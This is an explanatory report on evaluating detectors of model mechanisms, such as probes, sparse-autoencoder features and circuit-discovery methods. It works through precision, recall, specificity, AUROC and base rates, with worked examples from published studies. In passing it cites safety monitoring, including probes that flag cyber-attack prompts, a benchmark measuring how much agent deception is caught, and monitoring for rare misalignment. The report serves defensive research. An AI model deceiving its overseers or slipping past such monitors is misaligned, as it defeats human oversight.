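# Evaluating detectors of model mechanisms: why precision needs recall, specificity, balanced accuracy and AUROC beside it

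## Detectors of model mechanisms and the four counts that score them

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output, and what the numbers in between represent. Much of this research ends in a yes-or-no judgment, such as whether a prompt put a language model into a certain internal state, or whether a connection belongs to the part of the network that carries out a task. A detector of a model mechanism is a procedure that takes a model's internals, or traces of them, and returns such a judgment, present or absent.

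Researchers score a detector much as physicians score a medical test. They run it on cases for which they already have an answer, then count how often it was right and what kinds of errors it made. The same counts yield half a dozen summary figures, and a detector can do very well on some and badly on others. Precision, the share of positive verdicts that are right, is tempting to report alone because it seems to show how much to trust a positive verdict.

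### What the detectors judge

The most common kind of detector is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes as it processes an input. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used probes to pick out prompts that ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyber attacks. A language model splits text into tokens, pieces roughly the size of a short word, and computes one activation vector per token at each layer. The simplest design they compared takes the vectors from one middle layer, multiplies each by a learned set of weights, and averages the results over the prompt to give a single number. This takes very little extra compute, since the model computes the activations anyway. The unit, meaning the thing the probe judges, is a prompt.

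A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of learned directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers treat a feature as a concept detector if it is active when the concept is present and inactive otherwise. *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, similarly defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. Training such a detector requires no labelled examples, which is a large part of its appeal, and *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) tests SAE features as unsupervised concept detectors on images and text. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) scores every feature of an SAE as a yes-or-no classifier for the concept it matches best, judging one activation vector for one concept at a time.

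A circuit-discovery method is a detector that decides whether each connection, or edge, in a network belongs to a circuit, the subset of components and connections said to carry out a task. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built ACDC, which works backwards from the network's output. It replaces each edge's value in turn with the value from a corrupted prompt, in which the task is absent. If this moves the output probabilities further from the original model's by less than a set threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges are its positive verdicts.

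The last kind of detector uses an attention pattern to predict which rule a trained model follows. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small models to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the first, a string is correct if it has as many opening as closing parentheses; under the second, the parentheses must also nest, so ")(" fails. An attention head is a component that sets how much weight the model gives to each token, and in some models one head's weights separate positions where nesting has broken down from those where it holds. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the relevant strings. They predict that a model with at least one such head will follow the nesting rule on new strings where the two rules disagree.

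Here the unit is a whole trained model, and the verdict concerns only presence. When Li and colleagues flattened the attention weights, models with one type of hierarchical head followed the nesting rule more closely, so that type of head accompanies the rule without implementing it.

The unit can also be a single output. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use internal mechanisms to predict whether a model's answer is correct. Some evaluations mix two units. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents, measures the share of deception caught over trajectories (whole runs of an agent), but sets the threshold by a false alarm rate measured over single turns. Anyone who compares two detectors should first check which units each one is scored on.

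The base rate, π, is the share of units that are positive, meaning that they have the mechanism. It depends on the choice of unit and on the task. Conmy and colleagues divided GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,923 edges. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" with the name of the other person in the story. The reference circuit for this task has 1,041 edges, or 3.2% of the total. In another task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and the reference circuit has 262 edges, or 0.8%. The base rate is therefore about four times as high for the first task as for the second, although the network is the same.

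The spread of base firing probabilities is far wider in the artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, from 0.4 for the most common concept to 0.0005 for the rarest. This matters because precision depends on the base rate, and the internal states that worry safety researchers may well be near the bottom of that range. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, assumes that monitoring for rare misalignment will yield many examples of aligned behaviour and only a handful of misaligned behaviour.

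### Labels, scores and thresholds

To score a detector, researchers compare its verdict on each unit with a reference label, an independent judgement of whether the target is present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate their activation vectors themselves, so they know exactly which concepts went into each one. Li and colleagues ran every model on strings where the two rules give different answers and labelled a model positive if it applied the nesting rule to more than half of them. For the language-model tasks, Conmy and colleagues relied on circuits that earlier researchers had worked out by hand, and they warn that these circuits probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones.

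Most detectors do not return a verdict straight away. They return a score, a number that should be higher for positives than for negatives, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. In the notation of Kramár and colleagues, a probe computes *f*(*X*) from the activations *X* of a prompt, adds a constant *b*, squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 with the function σ, and flags the prompt if

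σ(*f*(*X*) + *b*) > τ,

where τ is the threshold. For SAE features Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the threshold at zero, so a feature counts as firing whenever its value is positive.

Unlike the other methods, ACDC does not score edges; it returns only a finished circuit for each setting of its threshold. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which compares circuit-discovery methods, therefore reports ACDC results at only 16 settings, whereas a method that scores every edge can be evaluated at each distinct score.

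Moving the threshold changes the verdicts but not the detector. A higher threshold can only remove flags, and it may remove them from both positives and negatives. Counts of right and wrong verdicts therefore apply only to the threshold used. That threshold and the resulting error rates make up the detector's operating point.

### The four counts

Each unit with both a label and a verdict falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a positive unit that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is a positive unit that it does not flag. A false positive (FP) is a negative unit that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a negative unit that it does not flag. The names for the errors vary across the field. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for example, calls false positives "spurious edges" and false negatives "missed edges".

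Suppose a detector classifies 10,000 units, of which 100 are positive. It flags 90% of the positives and 5% of the 9,900 negatives, which gives 90 true positives, 10 false negatives, 495 false positives and 9,405 true negatives.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive units | 90 (TP) | 10 (FN) | 100 |
| Negative units | 495 (FP) | 9,405 (TN) | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

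All the usual measures except the last one in the next table follow from these four numbers.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) | 9,495 / 10,000 = 94.95% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 90 / 585 = 15.4% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90 / 100 = 90% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 9,405 / 9,900 = 95% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + specificity) / 2 | (90% + 95%) / 2 = 92.5% |
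| AUROC | P(*s*⁺ > *s*⁻) + ½ P(*s*⁺ = *s*⁻) | requires the individual scores |

Recall is also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, and in medicine precision is called the positive predictive value. Many papers report the false positive rate, which is one minus specificity. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. In its formula, *s*⁺ is the score of a randomly drawn positive and *s*⁻ is the score of a randomly drawn negative, so AUROC is the probability that the positive scores higher, with ties counting half. The example has 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 such pairs, and the counts at a single threshold do not in general determine how all of them are ordered.

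The same formulas can recover missing counts when a paper reports percentages. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues examined 79 language models that turn English statements into questions, and report a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. The attention head that served as the detector was present in 59 of the models. A precision of 0.76 among 59 flagged models means 45 true positives, and if 45 is 0.85 of all the positives, there were 53 positives. The base rate was therefore 53 out of 79, or 67%, compared with 0.8% in the search for 262 edges among 32,923.

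### Why accuracy is no answer

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, can be higher for a procedure that never flags anything than for a detector that finds most of the positives. In the example, such a procedure would be wrong about all 100 positives and right about all 9,900 negatives, giving it an accuracy of 99%. The example detector finds 90 of the 100 positives, but its accuracy is 95%.

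The reason is visible once accuracy is split into its parts:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × specificity.

With a base rate of 1%, recall has a weight of 0.01 in accuracy and specificity a weight of 0.99. If the detector's recall fell from 90% to zero and its specificity stayed the same, its accuracy would drop by only 0.9 percentage points.

A detector is more accurate than the procedure that never flags anything only if its precision is above 50%. Never flagging makes one error per positive unit. A detector avoids one of these errors with each true positive and adds one with each false positive, so it makes fewer errors overall only if it has more true positives than false positives. The example detector has 90 true positives and 495 false positives. To be more accurate than never flagging at the same recall, it would need fewer than 90 false positives among the 9,900 negatives, which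 is a specificity above 99.09%.

The same arithmetic applies to published detectors. A circuit-discovery method that returned an empty circuit for the task with the years would be right about 99.2% of the roughly 33,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 edges on this task, all of which earlier work had found by hand. Assuming that all 68 are among the 262 edges in the reference circuit, ACDC has no false alarms, but its accuracy is 99.4%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than the empty circuit's.

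SAEs contain "dead" features, which stay at zero on every input and so never flag anything. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count them as wasted capacity. A dead feature would have an accuracy of 99.95% if matched to a concept with a base rate of 0.0005, and 60% if matched to one with a base rate of 0.4, though it is equally useless as a detector of either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso sensibly score their features by precision and recall instead of accuracy.

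The other measures for the example detector range from 15.4% to 95%, even though they all describe the same 10,000 verdicts, so we need to decide which of them shows that the detector works.

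## Precision and its dependence on the base rate

Only 15.4% of the example detector's flags are right, although neither of its error rates is especially bad. There are 99 negatives for every positive, so the 5% of negatives it wrongly flags (495 units) far outnumber the 90% of positives it correctly flags (90 units). If positives were more common, the same error rates would give a much higher precision.

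### Precision from Bayes' theorem

Recall and precision are both conditional probabilities, but they condition on different things. Recall is the probability of a flag given that the unit is positive, while precision is the probability that the unit is positive given a flag. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for turning a conditional probability around, connects them:

P(positive | flag) = P(positive) × P(flag | positive) / P(flag).

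P(positive) is the base rate π, and P(flag | positive) is recall, or TPR (true positive rate) in the formulas below. P(flag) has two parts, because a flag can fall on a positive or on a negative. Positives make up a share π of all units, and the detector flags a fraction TPR of them. Negatives make up the remaining 1 − π, and the detector flags a fraction FPR (false positive rate) of those. Adding the two parts gives

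precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

For the example detector, the numerator is 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009, and the denominator is 0.009 + (0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0585. Precision is therefore 0.009 / 0.0585 = 15.4%, the same as the result from the counts.

The theorem is easier to use with odds, the ratio of positives to negatives. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. If we write out the same formula for the probability that a flagged unit is negative, and divide one by the other, P(flag) cancels:

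precision / (1 − precision) = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR.

The odds after a flag are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, TPR/FPR. For the example detector, this ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. A flag raises the odds from 1:99 to 18:99, so the precision is again 18/117 = 15.4%.

The odds form separates the likelihood ratio, which depends on the detector's error rates at its operating point, from the odds before a flag, which depend only on the units being classified. Precision combines the two. The next table holds recall at 90% and specificity at 95% and varies only the base rate. Its last column gives the lift (precision divided by the base rate), which is how many times as likely a flagged unit is to be positive as a unit picked at random.

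| Base rate | Odds before a flag | Odds after a flag | Precision | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 18 to 1 | 94.7% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 18 to 9 | 66.7% | 6.7 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 18 to 99 | 15.4% | 15.4 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 18 to 999 | 1.8% | 17.7 |

A researcher who tested this detector on equal numbers of positives and negatives could truthfully report a precision of 94.7%. If someone used it to detect a state that occurs in one prompt out of a thousand, about 55 of every 56 flags would be false. The concepts in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data have a similar range of base rates. An SAE feature with these error rates would have a precision of 92.3% for the most common concept and 0.9% for the rarest.

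When positives are rare, precision depends much more on the false positive rate than on recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate has a precision of 1.8%. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 2.0%. Halving the false positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 3.5%. For half of the flags to be right at 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%.

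### An old complaint about psychological tests

Clinical psychologists had the same problem with tests meant to identify patients with a given diagnosis. In 1954, Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* used suicide to illustrate the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen (1955) stated the problem more broadly in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. In this literature, a sign is a test result that is supposed to indicate a condition, and a cutting score is what this report calls a threshold.

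Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They could not tell whether most published tests met this standard, partly because "base rates are virtually never reported". They also noticed that psychologists tended to treat the probability of the sign given the diagnosis (recall) as if it were the probability of the diagnosis given the sign (precision). *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* later examined this tendency experimentally.

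Meehl and Rosen require a detector to do better than never flagging anything, which is a demanding standard for rare conditions. The example detector fails it. But this standard gives a missed positive and a false alarm the same weight, and a detector that fails it may still be informative. Their complaint about missing base rates applies either way, because checking a detector against this standard, or computing its lift, requires knowing how common the positives were.

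### What a precision figure leaves open

A detector that works should at least flag a larger share of the positives than of the negatives, which means its likelihood ratio is above 1. By the odds formula, this is true exactly when precision is higher than the base rate. Anyone who argues from precision alone that a detector works therefore has to assume the base rate, and usually several other things as well.

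A detector can have high precision without any ability to tell positives from negatives. If 90% of the units are positive, a procedure that flags every unit has a precision of 90%. Its true positive rate and false positive rate are both 100%, and its lift is 1, so a flag doesn't change the odds that a unit is positive. A perfect detector would have a precision of 100% on these units, only ten percentage points higher.

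The attention-head detector of Li and colleagues is a milder case. Its precision on the language models that form questions is 0.76, but 67% of those models were positive, so the lift is only about 1.1. The counts worked out earlier also imply that 14 of the 59 flagged models were negatives. There were only 26 negatives in total, so the false positive rate is 54%.

A detector with low precision can still be useful when positives are rare. In the example, the detector flagged 585 units, of which 90 are positive, giving a precision of 15.4%. A random sample of 585 units would be expected to contain about six positives. Most of the flags are wrong, but a flagged unit is about 15 times as likely to be positive as a random one.

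Whether that is useful depends on what happens after a flag. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes how people who monitor computer systems lose a lot to false alarms if they act on every alarm, but make the detector useless if they ignore them all. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. The odds formula shows why more evidence can help. If a second detector with the same error rates but independent errors flagged the same unit, the odds would rise from 18:99 to 324:99, a probability of 77%. Two probes that read the same activations probably make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from combining them would be smaller.

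Two detectors with the same precision on the same units can differ greatly in how many positives they find. Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 units are positives. One detector flags 180 units, 90 of which are positives. Another flags two units, one of which is positive. Both have a precision of 50%, but the first has a recall of 90% and the second a recall of 1%.

| | Flags | True positives | False positives | Precision | Recall | FPR |
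|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad detector | 180 | 90 | 90 | 50% | 90% | 0.91% |
| Narrow detector | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

Both detectors have a precision of 50% and a lift of 50, so reporting the base rate alongside precision does not distinguish them. Given the base rate, precision determines the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, here 99, but not the size of either rate, because multiplying both by the same number leaves precision unchanged. Recall is needed to see that the narrow detector missed 99 of the 100 positives.

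Finally, people make the mistake of ranking detectors by precisions measured on datasets with different base rates. In the table of base rates, the example detector has a precision of 66.7% when 10% of units are positive. The broad detector has a precision of 50% when 1% are positive. The broad detector is still much better, because both find 90% of the positives but it flags only 0.91% of the negatives, while the example detector flags 5%.

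The same problem arises within a single network. In the GPT-2 Small tasks of Conmy and colleagues, the circuit for completing a name contains 3.2% of the edges and the circuit for completing a year contains 0.8%. A method with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 95% on both tasks would have a precision of 37% on names and 13% on years. The gap comes entirely from the difference in base rates, since recall and specificity are the same on both tasks.

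Lift does not solve this problem, because it also changes with the base rate. In the table, the same detector's lift ranges from 1.9 to 17.7. Lift can never exceed 1/π, which is 2 when half of the units are positive and 100 when 1% are. If both base rates are available, a reader can convert precision from one to the other by turning the reported precision into odds, dividing by the odds of the old base rate, and multiplying by the odds of the new one. A precision of 94.7% at a base rate of 50% is odds of 18 to 1, which become 18 to 999 at a base rate of 0.1%.

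This conversion assumes that TPR and FPR stay the same when the base rate changes. This assumption is reasonable if the new data contain the same kinds of positives and negatives in different proportions, but doubtful if the new negatives are harder to distinguish from the positives.

### Recovering the false positive rate from a published precision

The odds formula also works backwards. If a paper reports precision and recall, and the base rate is known, solving for the false positive rate gives

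FPR = TPR × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision.

*Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) is a good test case for this. Language models sometimes memorize passages of their training text and can repeat them word for word, which is a privacy risk if the passages contain personal information. Biderman and colleagues wanted to forecast which passages a model would memorize before anyone paid for the full training run. They used Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI.

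Their forecasting method uses a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through training. They give the checkpoint the first 32 tokens of a training sequence, and if it reproduces the next 32 exactly, they predict that the finished model will too. The unit is a training sequence, the detector is the checkpoint's output, and the reference label is the finished model's output.

The earliest checkpoint tested for Pythia-6.9B had seen 23 million of the 146 million training sequences. When it was used to predict which sequences the finished model would memorize, 92% of the sequences it flagged ended up memorized (a precision of 0.919), but it missed almost half of those the finished model memorized (a recall of 0.513).

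Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, later worked out the false positive rate behind these figures. They took the base rate to be about 1.1%, a number they attribute to Biderman and colleagues' paper. The formula then gives

FPR = 0.513 × (0.011 / 0.989) × (0.081 / 0.919) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

Out of 100,000 sequences, 1,100 are positive, and the checkpoint correctly flags about 564 of them. If its precision is 91.9%, it flags about 614 sequences in total, of which about 50 are false positives. With 98,900 negatives, the false positive rate is about 0.05%.

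Precision and recall alone do not determine how often a detector flags negatives, so an estimate of the false positive rate also depends on the base rate used. Biderman and colleagues report that a larger model, Pythia-12B, memorized 1.62% of sequences. Using that figure for the 6.9B model would raise the estimated false positive rate only slightly, to 0.07%. But if half of the sequences had been positive, the same precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of 4.5%, about 90 times as high as Dentan and colleagues' estimate.

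Biderman and colleagues also used smaller, fully trained models to forecast what Pythia-12B would memorize. The 1.62% is the right base rate for these forecasts, so the inversion gives the false positive rates that the paper does not list.

| Forecasting model | Precision | Recall | Implied FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.015% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.042% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.073% |
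| Pythia-6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.172% |

The smallest model, Pythia-70M, has the highest precision of the forecasters, and the largest, Pythia-6.9B, has the lowest. But for every million sequences, Pythia-6.9B correctly identifies about 12,900 of the 16,200 that Pythia-12B memorizes, with about 1,700 false alarms. Pythia-70M identifies about 3,200, with about 150 false alarms. An engineer worried about leaking private data would want the larger model's forecasts, provided there is enough compute to run it.

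Biderman and colleagues say they would accept low precision in return for high recall, because a false alarm may lead an engineer to abandon a cheap model that was fine, whereas a miss can lead to an expensive finished model that leaks data. They concluded that small models and early checkpoints are not reliable enough to predict whether the finished model will leak data, even though their precision was around 0.9. An earlier draft was more favourable because an error in the code had substantially inflated the checkpoints' recall.

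Dentan and colleagues report their detector's true and false positive rates because, they say, these do not depend on how common memorization is. Their method interrupts training on a classification task once the median training loss, a measure of the model's error, has fallen by 95%. It then measures how well the model's activations for each example account for that example's label, and flags the examples whose labels fit poorly, because models tend to memorize outliers.

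At the recommended threshold, the detector's recall averages 65.8% and its false positive rate 23.3% across five combinations of model and dataset. In one of those combinations, 2.8% of examples were positive. At that base rate, the average recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 7.5%.

The 7.5% precision is far below the 91.9% of the early Pythia checkpoint. The base rate is not the main reason, since the likelihood ratios also differ enormously, at about 3 and about 1,000. But the two results are hard to compare, because the teams define memorization differently and forecast at different stages. The Pythia method can only flag a sequence that the checkpoint has already memorized, whereas Dentan and colleagues try to find examples before the model memorizes them, while there is still time to protect them. When they adapted the Pythia method to their task and applied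 it that early, it performed close to chance on the model and dataset for which they show the comparison. The 91.9% precision and the error rates behind it were therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform in another setting.

Dentan and colleagues' results also qualify the claim that error rates don't depend on the base rate. When they required stronger evidence of memorization before labelling an example positive, there were fewer positives, and the detector separated them from the negatives more easily. The base rate changed because the definition of a positive changed, and changing the definition also affects recall.

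### When precision should come first

The strongest argument for reporting precision first comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered a small network that produces a million log records a day and assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 are positive. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and flagged only 1 negative in 100,000, its precision would be just 66%. With a more realistic recall of 70%, its precision would be 58%.

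Now suppose the detector flags 1 negative in 1,000, which is a specificity of 99.9%. If we group the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, the detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones. Precision falls to around 2%, even though the lift is almost 1,000. The alarms are statistically very informative, but Axelsson worried that the person on duty would stop looking at them.

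The evidence for this worry was indirect, because Axelsson knew of no experiments on how security staff react to false alarms and relied on studies of operators in settings such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. These seemed to indicate that most operators would lose faith in a device if half of its alarms were false. The share of false alarms that operators will tolerate is uncertain and surely depends on the work, but it is hard to dispute that too many will make them distrust a device. Axelsson concluded that we should judge false alarms against the number of intrusions we expect to detect, as precision does, instead of against the number of harmless events, as specificity does.

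The same reasoning applies whenever a detector produces a short list for people to check by hand. Suppose an interpretability team has time to examine 50 flagged SAE features or circuit edges. The team most needs to know how many of the 50 are likely to be real. At a precision of 15.4%, they would check about six or seven units for each real one, and at 50% they would check two. Specificity is a poor guide because 95% and 99.9% both sound excellent but lead to very different workloads. Recall matters less if the goal is to find a few good examples to study, but it matters a lot if the team then wants to claim that there are no others.

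Precision also has the advantage that it can be computed without a list of negatives, because it only requires a judgement on each item that the method returned. Specificity needs a definite set of negatives as its denominator. Such a set exists for circuit edges, because the network has a fixed number of connections. But someone who uses a sparse autoencoder to discover unknown concepts has no list of all the concepts that the model does not represent, so any specificity would depend on an arbitrary choice of what to count.

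Even in these cases, a report of precision should include the base rate. The team with 50 features to check wants to know whether the detector saves them work, which depends on how many real ones they would have found by picking features at random. At a precision of 50%, the detector cuts the work by a factor of 50 if the base rate is 1%, and saves nothing if the base rate is 50%. A team that plans to use the detector on new data also needs the base rate, because precision may be much lower there if the base rate is lower.

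The team can estimate the base rate without labeling every candidate. They can draw a random sample and check it manually in the same way as the flagged candidates, ideally without telling the checkers which are which. This takes many manual checks when positives are very rare, because at a base rate of 0.1% a sample of 1,000 would contain only one positive on average.

If there is no sensible way to draw a random candidate, the team can compare the detector's list with an equally long list from a simple rule, using the share of correct items on the second list in place of the base rate. Suppose 60 of the detector's 100 flagged features pass the check. If only two of the 100 comparison features pass, the detector finds far more correct features than the simple rule, but if 55 pass, it finds only slightly more.

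## Recall and what the detector misses

A team that checks 100 flagged features learns how many of the 100 are real, but not how many real ones the detector failed to flag. Recall accounts for these misses, but it is harder to measure than precision because the missed features are among those nobody checked.

### What activating examples leave out

To find out what an SAE feature or a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and check whether they share a concept. If 19 of the 20 strongest passages mention watermelons, they call it a watermelon feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most common way to evaluate a description of a neuron, and shows that it estimates P(concept present | neuron active), which is precision if we treat the neuron as the detector and the concept as its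 target. The researcher never sees the watermelon passages that leave the feature inactive, so the result could be 19 out of 20 whether the feature misses a tenth of all watermelon passages or nine tenths.

Oikarinen and colleagues confusingly call this same quantity "recall". They treat the description as the detector and the neuron's activity as the thing to predict, which swaps precision and recall. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) uses the word the same way when it objects that rating the strongest inputs does not test whether all inputs that fit a description make the neuron fire.

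Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the problem with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. The table gives the neuron's precision and recall, as defined earlier, as a detector of four candidate concepts.

| Proposed concept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% |
| Cat | 33% | 100% |
| Pet | 100% | 100% |
| Animal | 100% | 50% |

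Precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal". A researcher who looked only at the three active images could call the neuron an animal detector and wrongly expect it to respond to a flamingo. Measuring recall reveals this mistake, but recall alone cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog" or "cat".

The "animal" mistake also occurs in automated descriptions of SAE features. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that is active on the token "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If every "Tom" in the dataset follows "Hello", the description will probably be just "Tom", and it will get a perfect score because the automated check has no counterexamples to test it on. In an informal test, language models turned the descriptions of some features into text-search patterns, which served as the reference labels. About half of the features matched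 their patterns almost perfectly. The other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees, so their features detected what was described with high precision but lower recall.

### Testing features on new examples

To measure recall, researchers need positive examples that were not chosen because the feature activated on them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a language model to write such examples in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

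To measure a feature's sensitivity, they search 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate it and keep 15, each trimmed to the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. They show these passages to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini and ask for ten new texts that share whatever the passages have in common. They then run the new texts through the original model and its SAE. The sensitivity score is the fraction of new texts that activate the feature.

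GPT-4.1-mini receives only the passages, without a description of the feature. This matters because a bad description can lead someone to test a feature on the wrong texts, where it may fail even if it is reliable. In early trials, adding automated descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, and Tian and colleagues believe this was because some descriptions were too general.

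They applied the method to an SAE with about a million features, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Of 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 passed their filters, and most of those scored well on sensitivity. They also gave each feature an interpretability score, which measures how well a second language model can predict the feature's activity from a description. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

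About 6% of the features that look clearest to a reader of activating examples are inactive on at least half of the similar texts. Some of these 82 features may be in this group by chance, because each was tested on only ten texts. A feature that activates on 80% of similar texts will activate on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time. But it will activate on two or fewer less than once in 10,000 times, so this kind of chance cannot explain the 23 features that did.

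A more serious worry is that the generated texts were poor imitations, in which case the features correctly stayed inactive. Tian and colleagues tested this by showing people several activating passages for a feature next to one further text, without revealing where that text came from. Of 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, the annotators rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the activating passages, and only one "unrelated". Of 24 passages that did activate the feature, they rated 83% indistinguishable. With so few real passages, the four-point gap means little. The annotators were also paying attention, since they rated all 16 texts written for other features as unrelated or only weakly related. At least one annotator had co-written the paper, so it was important to hide the origin of each text.

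The position of the key word accounts for some of the misses. A feature's activity on a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the word meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it in about 30% of the generated texts. Features failed to activate more often on these texts, though they still activated on most of them. Eight of the interpretable features had a sensitivity of zero, and Tian and colleagues suspect that the texts for three of these began too abruptly.

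Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider (had more features). Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million, so the share of similar texts that a feature misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after adjusting for how often features are active, and appeared across seven types of SAE on two models. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better and have features that are easier to interpret, so choosing an SAE on those grounds would tend to favor one whose features miss more.

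All these figures cover only selected features. Tian and colleagues dropped features with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and those that failed to activate on more than a tenth of their trimmed passages. The trimming filter alone removed 51% of features from the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% from those with a million. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, it raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98. Some of the features removed by this filter probably need more than ten tokens of context, while others may be unreliable, and the test cannot distinguish the two. The 15-passage minimum also excludes rare features, which could include the ones that matter most for safety.

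High sensitivity also doesn't guarantee high recall for the concept a person has in mind, because the new texts imitate the passages that activated the feature. If the feature for "Tom" is active only after "Hello", GPT-4.1-mini will receive 15 passages containing "Hello Tom" and probably write ten more, and the feature will score close to 1 even though it misses every other mention of Tom. Sensitivity measures recall for the narrowest concept that fits the activating examples. To measure recall for a broader concept, such as "harmful requests", someone still has to collect positives without using the feature to choose them.

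### Feature absorption

One cause of missed positives is the SAE training objective, which rewards reconstructing each activation vector accurately with few active features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed in *A is for Absorption* that this objective favors switching off a general feature whenever a more specific one is active, and called the result feature absorption.

For the word "short", the solution easiest for a human to read has two active features, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Because every "short" starts with S, the SAE can instead build the S direction into the "short" feature and leave the S feature off. The reconstruction is just as accurate with one fewer active feature, but the S feature now misses a positive.

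Chanin and colleagues first produced the effect with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. They then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only alongside another that was present in 25%. The feature for the more common concept then activated only when the rarer one was absent. It was active on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, which works out to a precision of 100% and a recall of 80%.

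Chanin and colleagues found a feature, number 6510, in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seems to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a precision of 99% with a recall of 69% gives the same 0.81 as the reverse. Feature 6510 was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could detect the S. A feature that responds to variants of "short" was active instead. Setting that feature to zero reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature did. The effect disappeared once they had removed the S direction from the feature, so the model had been using that direction.

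Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of published ones. Changing how many features were active at once shifted the balance between errors but didn't eliminate them. Letter features tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with few active features, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with many.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later reproduced this trade-off in their artificial data. No type of SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88. Supervised probes trained on the same activations reached an average recall of 0.968 and a precision of 0.980 on the 4,096 most common concepts. The activations therefore contained the information needed to recognise these concepts, but the SAE features did not capture all of it.

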